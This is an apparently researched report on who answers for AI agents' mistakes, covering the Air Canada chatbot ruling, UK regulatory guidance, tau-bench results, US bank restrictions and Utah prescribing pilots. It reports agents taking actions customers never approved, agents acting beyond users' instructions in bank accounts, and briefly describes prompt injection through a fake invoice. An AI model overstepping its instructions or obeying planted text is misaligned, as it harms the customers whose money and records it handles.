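British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decides small claims quickly and informally. Rivers decided the case from written submissions, without an oral hearing, and an employee represented the airline. Moffatt could enforce the order through the provincial court, but other courts do not have to follow the reasoning. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considered it a milestone, but an incremental one, because earlier law already covered liability for pre-programmed automated tools.

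The analysis of negligence is especially thin. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care but did not describe what would have been enough. In its defence, a company might show that it regularly tested its chatbot against its policy pages, or that it displayed a clear warning beside each answer. Rivers mentioned neither, so the decision is little help in predicting whether either defence would succeed.

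The decision also does not describe the chatbot's technology, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The chatbot may have used a language model, or it may have given a reply that an employee had written in advance. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after Moffatt's conversation. The case is therefore poor evidence about hallucination, though the cause of the error did not affect who was responsible.

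The ruling also doesn't settle what a public body owes its users. Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, and GOV.UK Chat doesn't sell anything.

Even with these limits, the case shows that an operator can be liable for an agent that only gives advice. Moffatt made every decision, but relied on the airline's chatbot, which had misstated a rule the airline controlled.

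### Wrong answers and wrong refunds in UK guidance

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer protection law, takes a similar view in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It says a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers, which for a large company is a far greater risk than the $812 award in *Moffatt*.

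The guidance covers both wrong information and wrong actions. In one example, an agent keeps giving customers wrong information about a product's features or their cancellation rights. In another, an agent that decides refund requests sometimes overlooks the company's extended returns policy. In both cases, the CMA advises that someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, and that the business should quickly correct the agent's prompts or workflows when it finds a problem.

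This puts the job of checking on the business, which knows its own policies and can review many conversations at once. The experiments on readers suggest that customers will seldom check. The CMA also tells businesses to make sure their agents do not mislead customers by leaving things out, so an omission could put a shop in breach of the law, as a false statement could.

The CMA does expect stronger controls on actions. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper it published alongside the guidance, warns that errors by agents acting on their own could be costly, particularly when they involve financial decisions, contract changes or disruption to services. The paper describes an imagined agent that looks for better deals, switches a customer's energy or broadband provider and cancels unused subscriptions. Its suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions,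 detailed logs, and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions.

### When the agent belongs to the customer

Air Canada's chatbot gave information on behalf of the airline. A personal agent acts for the customer, often in dealings with businesses that had no part in building it, so responsibility for its mistakes is harder to assign. The CMA has worked on this with three other regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom, which regulates communications.

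The DRCF regulators' joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), reports that the regulators welcomed such agents but warned that they could "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones". The risks they listed include misleading recommendations, fraud and unexpected sharing of personal data. They asked businesses to consider who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right.

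Consumers trust agents much more with information than with actions. In one survey that Lewis Silkin cites from a later DRCF report, 66% trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order. People also worried far more about an unauthorised payment they could not undo than about a bad café recommendation. It is reasonable to worry less about a café recommendation, but Moffatt lost several hundred dollars after Air Canada's chatbot gave him wrong information about a price.

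On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of companies launching personal agents (DRCF, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), companies should talk to regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and assess later product changes against them. The regulators complained that engagement had not been "consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

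Later changes matter because a software update can let an agent that only gave information start taking actions. Legal 500 gives the example of a retailer that will let an outside agent check an order's status but wants to assess separately a feature that can start a return or request a refund.

In finance, an agent may need authorisation even if it carries out no transactions. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. But the activities that may require authorisation also include financial advice and credit broking. An assistant that explains a household's spending could therefore come under regulation once it starts recommending loans, even if the customer submits every application.

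### Who pays for Muse's mistakes

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026. Muse can shop and make payments for its users, with their approval. The same day, CMA (2026) stated that an agent's terms should not surprise consumers about who is responsible if something goes wrong, and that Meta had made its terms fairer after talks with the regulator. The ICO has arranged for Meta to report to it voluntarily as the product develops. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, expects the ICO to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

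Bambridge (2026), in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more liability*, found that Meta is responsible for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK than in the US. Elbalad News' *بوليتيكو*, an Arabic account of the comparison, reports that the US terms cap Meta's liability at US$250, except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud, while the UK terms have no cap. The US terms also exclude liability for Muse's unintended, mistaken or unauthorised actions as far as the law allows.

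Under its UK terms, Meta must use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). The terms also warn that Muse's output may be inaccurate and that it may not complete actions as intended. A wrong answer or a wrong purchase may therefore not be enough on its own for a claim. As in Moffatt's case, much could depend on how careful the company was. Elbalad News reports that the courts have yet to test this standard on AI agents.

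The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, has proposed a stricter rule that would treat software, including AI, as a product under product liability law. Companies could then be liable for certain kinds of damage even if they had been careful. Some US banks' terms instead make customers responsible for what their agents do.

Muse asks for approval before it completes a purchase, and Media Drum World notes that users who approve a wrong order may struggle to argue that the mistake was not theirs. But if Muse described a non-refundable ticket as refundable, a user who approved the purchase relying on that description would be in much the same position as Moffatt, who also made a purchase because of a wrong answer about a refund.

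A spending limit reduces the possible loss even when the user approves the wrong purchase. Days before Muse's launch, an AI agent bought nine mini pizzas from Papa John's in an FCA-supervised test with Lloyds Bank and the payment company TrueLayer. The agent had a spending limit per transaction and per month, and never received the account's security details. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, and Media Drum World points out that this does not give the agent its own spending limit.

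## Tau-bench: testing agents that change customer records under written rules

A spending limit caps the loss from a wrong purchase, but a company also needs to know how often its agent will get a transaction wrong. Tau-bench (τ-bench), released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, measures how often agents make such errors in customer service. The agent talks to a customer, follows a written company policy and changes records in a database. A program then checks whether the records are right. A refund is grounded if the policy supports it, just as an answer is grounded if a source supports it.

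### How the test works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents at two imaginary companies, a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and the airline has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. The agent has the company's policy in its prompt and a set of tools, which are commands that read or change the database.

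In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it tells the customer that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, and if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle.

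Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that the policy allows only one correct final state of the records. The conversation can take any course, and no judge model is needed to grade it.

### How a missed rule becomes a wrong exchange

The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent must collect every item the customer wants to exchange before it does anything. Yao and colleagues show what happened when GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, overlooked this rule:

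1. The customer asked about "a couple of exchanges" on a delivered order and started with a keyboard.
2. The agent found a suitable keyboard, listed both keyboards' prices, said the customer would get the difference back and asked for confirmation. The customer agreed.
3. The agent exchanged the keyboard alone. The missed rule became a wrong transaction here, because the order's status changed from "delivered" to "exchange requested", which ruled out any further exchange.
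4. The customer then asked to exchange a thermostat from the same order. The agent found the right one and got approval, but the database refused.
5. The agent passed the case to human staff with a note that the order's status was still "delivered", which was no longer true.

The details the customer approved in step 2 were accurate, but the agent had left out the crucial fact that exchanging the keyboard would mean giving up the thermostat. Asking for approval gave the customer no more protection than a link gives a reader who doesn't know what to look for in the source.

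The shop's software enforced the rule, but only once it was too late to help. The airline's software leaves much of the policy unenforced. For example, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but the tool for changing flights will make them anyway. An agent that misreads that rule makes a forbidden change and gets no error message.

Yao and colleagues examined 40 shop tasks that GPT-4o failed and attributed four to faults in the customer's instructions. In 55% of the other 36, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it took the wrong kind of action, as with the keyboard, and in 19% it handled only part of the request.

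Tau-bench also tested GPT-4o without the written policy. The model's score fell only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks, but from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks, where baggage allowances depend on both membership and cabin. In the shop, then, the agent had mostly been acting on common sense that happened to match the rules. Like correct answers from memory, such actions could become wrong as soon as the shop changed a rule.

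### Pass^k: succeeding every time

A company that handles the same request thousands of times needs an agent that gets it right every time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts at the same task succeed. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, because they can test several drafts and keep one that works. A customer service agent can't do this because it gets only one chance with each customer.

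If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times, count the successes, *c*, and calculate

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at one task. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten attempts, and nine of those groups contain no failure, so the estimate for this task is 9/45, or 20%. A task with ten successes would score 100%. Estimates for single tasks vary widely, but for an agent with a true success rate of 90% on every task they average out at 43%.

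An agent's average score is a poor basis for this calculation because attempts at the same task share a request, records, policy and model. If a task depends on a rule that the model tends to misread, the agent will fail it nearly every time. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of its attempts in the shop. If every task had been equally hard, it would have had only a 2% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.61⁸). The measured figure was about 25%, so the failures must have clustered on certain tasks.

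Because of this clustering, a company could test which requests its agent handles reliably and let it act only on those. If the agent also acts on the others, it may repeat the same mistake with customer after customer until someone notices.

### Higher scores and faulty tasks

GPT-4o scored highest of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, with 61% in the shop and 35% in the main airline results. The next version, tau²-bench, added 114 tasks about phone service, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). In these, the customer also has tools, and the agent has to guide the customer in using them. By 2026, leading models regularly scored above 80% on all three sets of tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*.

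Nearly half of the original airline tasks were faulty. *Benchmark*, an online ranking hosted at Princeton University, keeps only 26 of the 50. Some of the excluded tasks had unclear instructions or involved dates that had already passed. Others had answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy failed. The best agent in the ranking scored 83% on the remaining 26 tasks.

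In December 2025, the maintainers of a related ranking, *TAU-bench Airline*, withdrew one agent's results because the worked examples in its instructions included tasks from the test. Sierra's 2026 release, tau³-bench, included corrections from outside users. But *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version, lists unsolvable tasks and tasks with no unique correct outcome among the benchmark's remaining faults.

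### Tau-Knowledge: finding the rules before acting

In the older tests the agent has the whole policy in its prompt, but real companies spread their rules over many documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary bank with 698 documents, totaling about 150,000 words. The documents cover the bank's product terms and internal procedures, such as how to replace a stolen card. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents, and the longest requires 33 calls.

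The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51, including the ones for opening and closing accounts, appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find a tool's name there and unlock it before using it. An agent that never finds the procedure for closing an account can't close one. But an agent that does find it may still miss a rule in another document that makes closing the account a mistake.

One of the 97 tasks shows how this can happen. A customer asks the bank to do four things in this order:

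1. Close a savings account.
2. Open a business checking account.
3. Close a personal checking account.
4. Open a new savings account.

The bank doesn't open business accounts for anyone with a closed account on record, so the first request would block the second. A new savings account requires an existing account that is at least 14 days old, and closing the personal checking account would leave only one that is 12 days old. The agent must open both new accounts, move the money and then close the old ones. If the agent suggests this order, the customer objects that closing accounts first is more logical, and the agent has to explain why it isn't.

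Language models wrote most of the bank's documents from a structured list of products, fees and limits. People then built the tasks with help from the models. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that an agent could complete each one using only the documents listed as necessary.

Shi and colleagues then separated failures to find the right documents from failures to apply them. In one setting, the agent searched the documents itself. In another, it received exactly the documents the task required. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded in each setting. The figures for the first setting come from agents that explored the documents as computer files, the search method that worked best on average.

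| Model | Agent searches | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 11.6 | 15.7 |
| Average | 19.2 | 32.2 |

Supplying the right documents raised the average success rate by 13 points, but two-thirds of attempts still failed, so perfect search would have prevented only about one failure in six. In the remaining failures, the models had the rules but applied them wrongly. The amount of reading can't explain this, since the documents for a typical task come to roughly 4,000 words.

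That calculation understates how often search failed, because an attempt can fail for both reasons at once. With one search tool, Claude 4.5 Opus retrieved 57% of the documents it needed, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning retrieved 28%. Irrelevant documents also hurt performance. When Shi and colleagues put the bank's entire collection in the prompt, the best score was about 12%.

Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If the 9.5 tool calls in an average task succeeded or failed independently, an agent that got each one right 91% of the time would complete about 41% of tasks, close to the best score of 40% with the right documents supplied.

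Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed attempts and group the explanations. The most common group, about 23% of failures, involved inefficient searching and unjustified assumptions. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, for example, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards. Another 14.5% came from misjudging how products interact, such as choosing a savings account for its promotional bonus when another account paid more without one. About 5% came from doing things in the wrong order.

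In about 4% of cases, the agent believed the customer over the bank's records. In one test, a customer disputed a transaction, and the system showed that the dispute was still under review. The customer then claimed that the bank had approved all the disputes and asked for the credit. Many agents applied it without checking.

### Later results on the banking tasks

Scores have risen since the paper appeared in March 2026. Sierra later reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 37.4% of attempts and passed all four attempts on 20.6% of tasks. The second figure is about 50% higher than the paper's best result, 13.4%, which GPT-5.2 achieved with a different search tool. Sierra instead compares it with an earlier 9.3% and describes it as more than double.

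GPT-5.5 also searched less than GPT-5.2, 9.1 times per task instead of 19.4, and used more precise queries. Sierra found that the strongest agents search again when the conversation changes, such as when a customer mentions a medical emergency, while weaker ones rely on their first search. Many models also take the right actions but add others the customer never approved, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card.

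The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are within a point of it. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so small differences between its scores and Sierra's mean little. It replaced the test in its main index in September 2026, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, so the newest models may be missing. Even so, a bank could not rely on an agent that gets about half of such requests wrong.

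### Simulated and real customers

A simulated customer can ruin a test by departing from its instructions. Shi and colleagues had two customer service experts read 194 conversations. They found only four in which the simulated customer had made a mistake that could have stopped a correct agent from succeeding.

The simulated customers may still differ from real ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations don't reproduce differences in expertise, local ways of speaking, or badly written and ambiguous messages. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) notes the criticism that simulated users may lack the unpredictability of real people.

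With real customers, scores could be lower if confused customers leave out the detail that determines which rule applies, or higher if attentive ones catch errors. In one of the original shop tasks, the customer wanted a less bright desk lamp, preferably with a mains adapter. GPT-4o recommended the wrong lamp, and the simulated customer approved it without checking its features. Some real customers would have noticed the mistake, though the experiments on readers suggest that many would not.

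### What fixed rules can check

Transactions are easier to check than most advice because they can be compared with exact records. GPT-4o used a nonexistent customer, product, order or item number in about one tool call for every two shop tasks. These errors are like invented links, but they did no damage because the database rejects unknown numbers.

Software can check many written rules in the same way. The airline allows a passenger to cancel an unused reservation if at least one of these conditions holds:

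- The passenger booked within the last 24 hours.
- The airline cancelled the flight.
- The ticket is in business class.
- The passenger has travel insurance and is cancelling for health or weather reasons.

The database records the booking time, the flight's status, the cabin and the insurance. Only the passenger's reason has to come from the conversation. A few lines of code could therefore block most forbidden cancellations, even if the agent misread the policy. Code could not have checked GOV.UK Chat's answer about giving a house to a sister in the same way, because the answer depended on facts the chatbot did not have.

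Such checks catch forbidden actions, but they miss actions that the rules allow and the customer didn't want, such as exchanging the lamp for the wrong model. A check can also come too late, as when the database refused the thermostat. If the bank's agent closed the savings account first, a rule check would correctly block the opening of the business account, leaving the customer with neither. To prevent that, the software would have to check the whole plan before the agent took the first step.

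Tau-bench has an answer key, which a live system lacks. People worked out the correct final records in advance, so a program can compare the agent's results with them. With a real request, the company can check whether an action was allowed, but often not whether it was what the customer needed.

An agent can also break the rules and still leave the correct final records. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without asking for the confirmation the policy requires and still pass. ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks, therefore scores safety as well. Koc's (2026) *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* bases the tasks on patterns in real use. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that about 10% of attempts that produced broadly the right result failed at least one safety requirement. The best model,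 GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task about bills, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect payments 40% of the time.

A program with access to the payment records could catch a duplicate payment whether an agent recommended it or tried to make it. The invented shop could use similar software to confirm, before any money moves, that the order exists, that the shop delivered it within the past 30 days and has not already refunded it, and that the amount matches the price paid. The software could not confirm that the coat is unused. Someone would have to inspect it, so the agent should not pay that refund until the coat comes back.

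## US banks and the Utah prescribing pilots: who lets an agent act

A shop can check its own agent's refunds against its records, but a bank has much less control over a customer's agent that logs in from outside. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can spend their users' money. By late October, several of the largest US banks had restricted such agents. Utah, meanwhile, was testing AI on work that normally requires a medical licence. One pilot covers renewals of common prescriptions, and since 5 October another has covered first prescriptions for acne.

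### What the banks block

An agent with a customer's username and password can do whatever the customer can do online. According to the National Law Review's legal comparison, *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, the bank's systems can't distinguish the agent from the customer. The agent therefore has no limits of its own and leaves no separate record of what it did. The comparison covers four institutions that acted between 13 and 20 October. The table adds Bank of America, whose restrictions appear in The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*.

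| Institution | What outside agents may not do | Read-only access | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Log in, move money or pay bills | Balances and other data, through providers such as Plaid | From January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does |
| Citi | Log in or carry out transactions | Limited, through certain providers | The customer, for anything done with access the customer granted |
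| Bank of America | Use deposits freely, while the bank works out who is liable | No policy reported | Possibly the customer, after sharing login details |
| Charles Schwab | Move clients' money | In development | No new terms reported |
| Wells Fargo | No general ban, but the bank may block particular tools | Through data-sharing providers | The customer, who uses an agent at their own risk |

Morgan Stanley also blocks outside agents, according to International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Smaller banks have followed. PNC's new agreement bars agents from transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*, which summarises reporting by Yahoo Finance and Snopes. Ally and Citizens have warned customers about their responsibility for agents they authorise.

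### Who answers for an agent's mistake

In November, a Citi spokesperson told TechCrunch that the bank had updated its user agreement to reinforce that customers are responsible for what an agent does with access they gave it. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* repeats the statement and adds that customers take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools.

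Under terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat requests from an agent as if they came directly from the customer (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*). This extends a rule the bank already had for people. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers were responsible for transactions by anyone they had authorised, including transactions they "did not want or intend".

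But a person the customer authorises gets a separate username and password, and the customer can limit some users to viewing the account. An agent that logs in with the customer's own password has no such limit. The old rule rested on the assumption that customers could choose how much power to hand over.

The new terms may not settle who pays. Regulation E, a federal rule, limits consumers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers and requires banks to investigate errors that customers report, according to American Banker. If a customer lets an agent pay an electricity bill and it also sends $500 to a stranger, the bank could argue that the customer authorised the transfer by sharing the password. The customer could argue that the permission covered only the bill. A warning in a contract does not automatically make the customer responsible for every such loss, according to EURweb.

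Air Canada had to pay for what its own chatbot told a passenger. Here the bank neither built nor chose the agent, so it is easier to understand why the bank wants to avoid the loss. But the customer can't inspect the agent's software either, and may be much less able to afford a mistake.

### Read-only finance tools

With read-only access, the customer asks the bank to share data through an approved connection, so the agent never needs the password. The agent can use the connection to see balances and transactions but not to make payments. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have long worked in a similar way.

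AI companies now offer tools of this kind. TechRadar reports that Google has added a read-only feature to Gemini, through Google Wallet, that analyses spending and tracks payments. Anthropic launched a similar tool in November.

Schwab plans connections that let an agent check balances and do research but not move money. The connections will use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the protocol does not itself make a connection read-only. Schwab has to set the permissions that way.

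The legal basis for such connections in the US is uncertain. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that required banks to share customers' data, free of charge, with third parties those customers had authorised. Banking groups sued, a federal court blocked enforcement, and the bureau is rewriting the rule. According to The National Law Review, the open questions include whether banks may charge for the data and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. That definition could include or exclude AI agents.

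Read-only access can make advice better grounded because the agent uses the customer's own records instead of general guidance. But those records may be out of date. Wells Fargo warns in its agreement that balances for some accounts may show activity only up to the close of the previous business day. If a customer has $1,000 in such an account and spends $300 in the morning, an agent that reads the record correctly could still report $1,000 that afternoon. A customer who then pays an $800 bill would be $100 short, even though the agent moved no money.

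### Why the banks restrict agents

On 22 October, Axios reported that major banks had found unauthorised agents in customers' accounts. Some seemed to be acting beyond their users' instructions, and some had contacted bank call centres. One executive called the situation "horrifying", according to The New Republic's *AI Bots Are Accessing People’s Bank Accounts Unprompted*.

That headline overstates the evidence. In many of the cases, customers had given the agents their login details and permission to use the account, but the bank had not approved the access. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms. Digital Trends reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the bank blocked 10 to 20 attempts by major agents a week, which he told Reuters was "not many". The banks are acting mostly to prevent possible harm. International Business Times UK notes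 that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses to customers.

The banks' first concern is authorisation. A customer might ask an assistant to review a month's spending without expecting it to move money, but the customer's password lets it do both. Business Today reports that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands.

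Sharing a password also weakens login security. Many banks ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, to confirm that the customer is present. When an agent logs in with the customer's credentials, the check no longer confirms this. Criminals may also pose as legitimate agents, or they can use prompt injection, planting instructions in text that an agent will read. A fake invoice, for example, might contain an instruction to send the payment to a different account.

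Liability is harder for a bank to settle by itself. "Who's liable?" Wurster asked when explaining Schwab's policy to Bloomberg. Bank of America is working on rules for who bears the loss from a payment an AI authorised. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that the bank wanted a person to approve money leaving an account.

Some payments are also hard to reverse. JPMorgan warns customers that it may be unable to undo transactions they authorised. In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the financial planning company Wealth.com, said there is "really no undo button" for wire transfers.

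Critics point to a less public-spirited reason, which is that agents could cost the banks money. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. A report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, examined how much the banks could lose. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings.

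Read-only access fits this interest well. An agent can tell a customer about a better account, but the customer still has to open it and transfer the money, and many won't bother. The policy also fits the security concerns, so it doesn't show which matters more. A better test may come if Meta completes Poppy, a protocol it is developing to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. If banks could reliably identify an agent and confirm its instructions, but still refused transfers to the customer's own savings account elsewhere, protecting deposits would become the more likely explanation.

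Grounding plays little part in the banks' reasons. Their public statements concern who controls an account and who pays for a mistake, not whether agents misread the sources they use. The clearest concern about grounding came from outside the banks, from Lohrfink, who warned that a model may rely on outdated training data, such as old tax law, when it makes a financial calculation.

Prompt injection is more closely related to grounding, because it exploits an agent's trust in a bad source. Using only verified sources would help against the fake invoice. But an agent that never misread a page would still be blocked at JPMorgan or Citi, because it would still be an outside program logging in as the customer. None of the announced policies sets an accuracy score that would give an agent access.

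### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, by contrast, known companies asked for permission. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the relevant regulator to relax a state rule for one company and one product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, such a pilot may last 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, and the office can end it at any time.

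The first prescribing pilot went to the company Doctronic in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how its AI handles a request to renew, for example, a blood-pressure medicine:

1. An outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI matches the name and reads the medicine and dose.
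3. The system checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
4. The AI asks why the patient takes the medicine, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

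The AI can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only medicines on a published list, which originally had 192 entries. The state later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine.

The third step protects against an outdated source. A label may show last year's dose, and the second record can reveal the change.

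Other parts of the decision can't be checked against a second record. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) objected that the system can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. If the patient reports feeling well but has dangerously high blood pressure, the AI's decision could be consistent with all the information it has and still be wrong. Doctronic's proposal also refers to "evidence-based clinical guidelines" without naming them, so outsiders can't check which rule supports a particular renewal.

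### Moving from approval to sampling

Under the original agreement, physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI can send renewals itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first step. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. This is sensible, because 250 successful renewals of blood-pressure pills would reveal little about how the AI handles antidepressants.

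Early coverage overstated the AI's autonomy. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Utah was letting an AI prescribe with "no doctor required". In April, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

That letter was a reply to 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, who had asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They were concerned that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused, saying that a physician was already reviewing each decision. That answers their objection to the first phase, but in the later phases a mistaken renewal could reach the patient before a physician sees it.

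Other experts are divided. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, called the safeguards meaningful in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* raises more concern about medicines that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly. Even a recent record may be out of date for such patients.

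The published results are limited. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system fail found possible weaknesses, though the state judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. The state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

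In its application, Doctronic also cites its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study is weak evidence about renewals, where the main danger is continuing a medicine after the patient's circumstances have changed.

### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot gives an AI a larger decision, because no physician has chosen the treatment beforehand. The company limits possible harm by restricting what the AI can prescribe. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the AI can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, hormonal treatments or isotretinoin, a strong acne drug better known as Accutane.

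Patients scan their faces with an app and spend 10 to 15 minutes on a medical questionnaire. The AI scores the acne from clear to severe, weighs the score against the patient's answers and selects a treatment from pathways that physicians have approved. Fixed rules, which the state calls hard stops, block or refer some patients, including those who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding and those with severe acne.

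These rules are only as reliable as the information they are applied to. If a patient does not yet know that she is pregnant, neither the photograph nor the questionnaire will reveal it, so the rule against treating pregnant patients will not exclude her.

Human review decreases in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Physicians approve every prescription before it goes out |
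| 2 | Next 400 | The AI sends prescriptions, and physicians review all of them weekly |
| 3 | After the first 500 | Physicians review at least 10% each month |

In the first stage, the state requires two independent Utah physicians to approve each prescription. Accounts of the later stages differ. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, but the state describes weekly reviews followed by a monthly one.

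To leave that stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops. A clean record over 100 patients is limited evidence of safety. An AI that missed a hard stop in 1% of cases would still have about a 37% chance of missing none in 100 cases (0.99¹⁰⁰), but less than a 1% chance of missing none in 500. The full review in the second stage therefore adds important evidence, although the patient may already have the medicine when a physician finds a mistake.

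A 95% agreement rate also allows many disputed prescriptions. At that rate, physicians would disagree with 20 of the 400 in the second stage. If the AI then wrote 1,000 more, physicians would dispute 50 if they reviewed them all, but a random 10% sample would include only about five of those.

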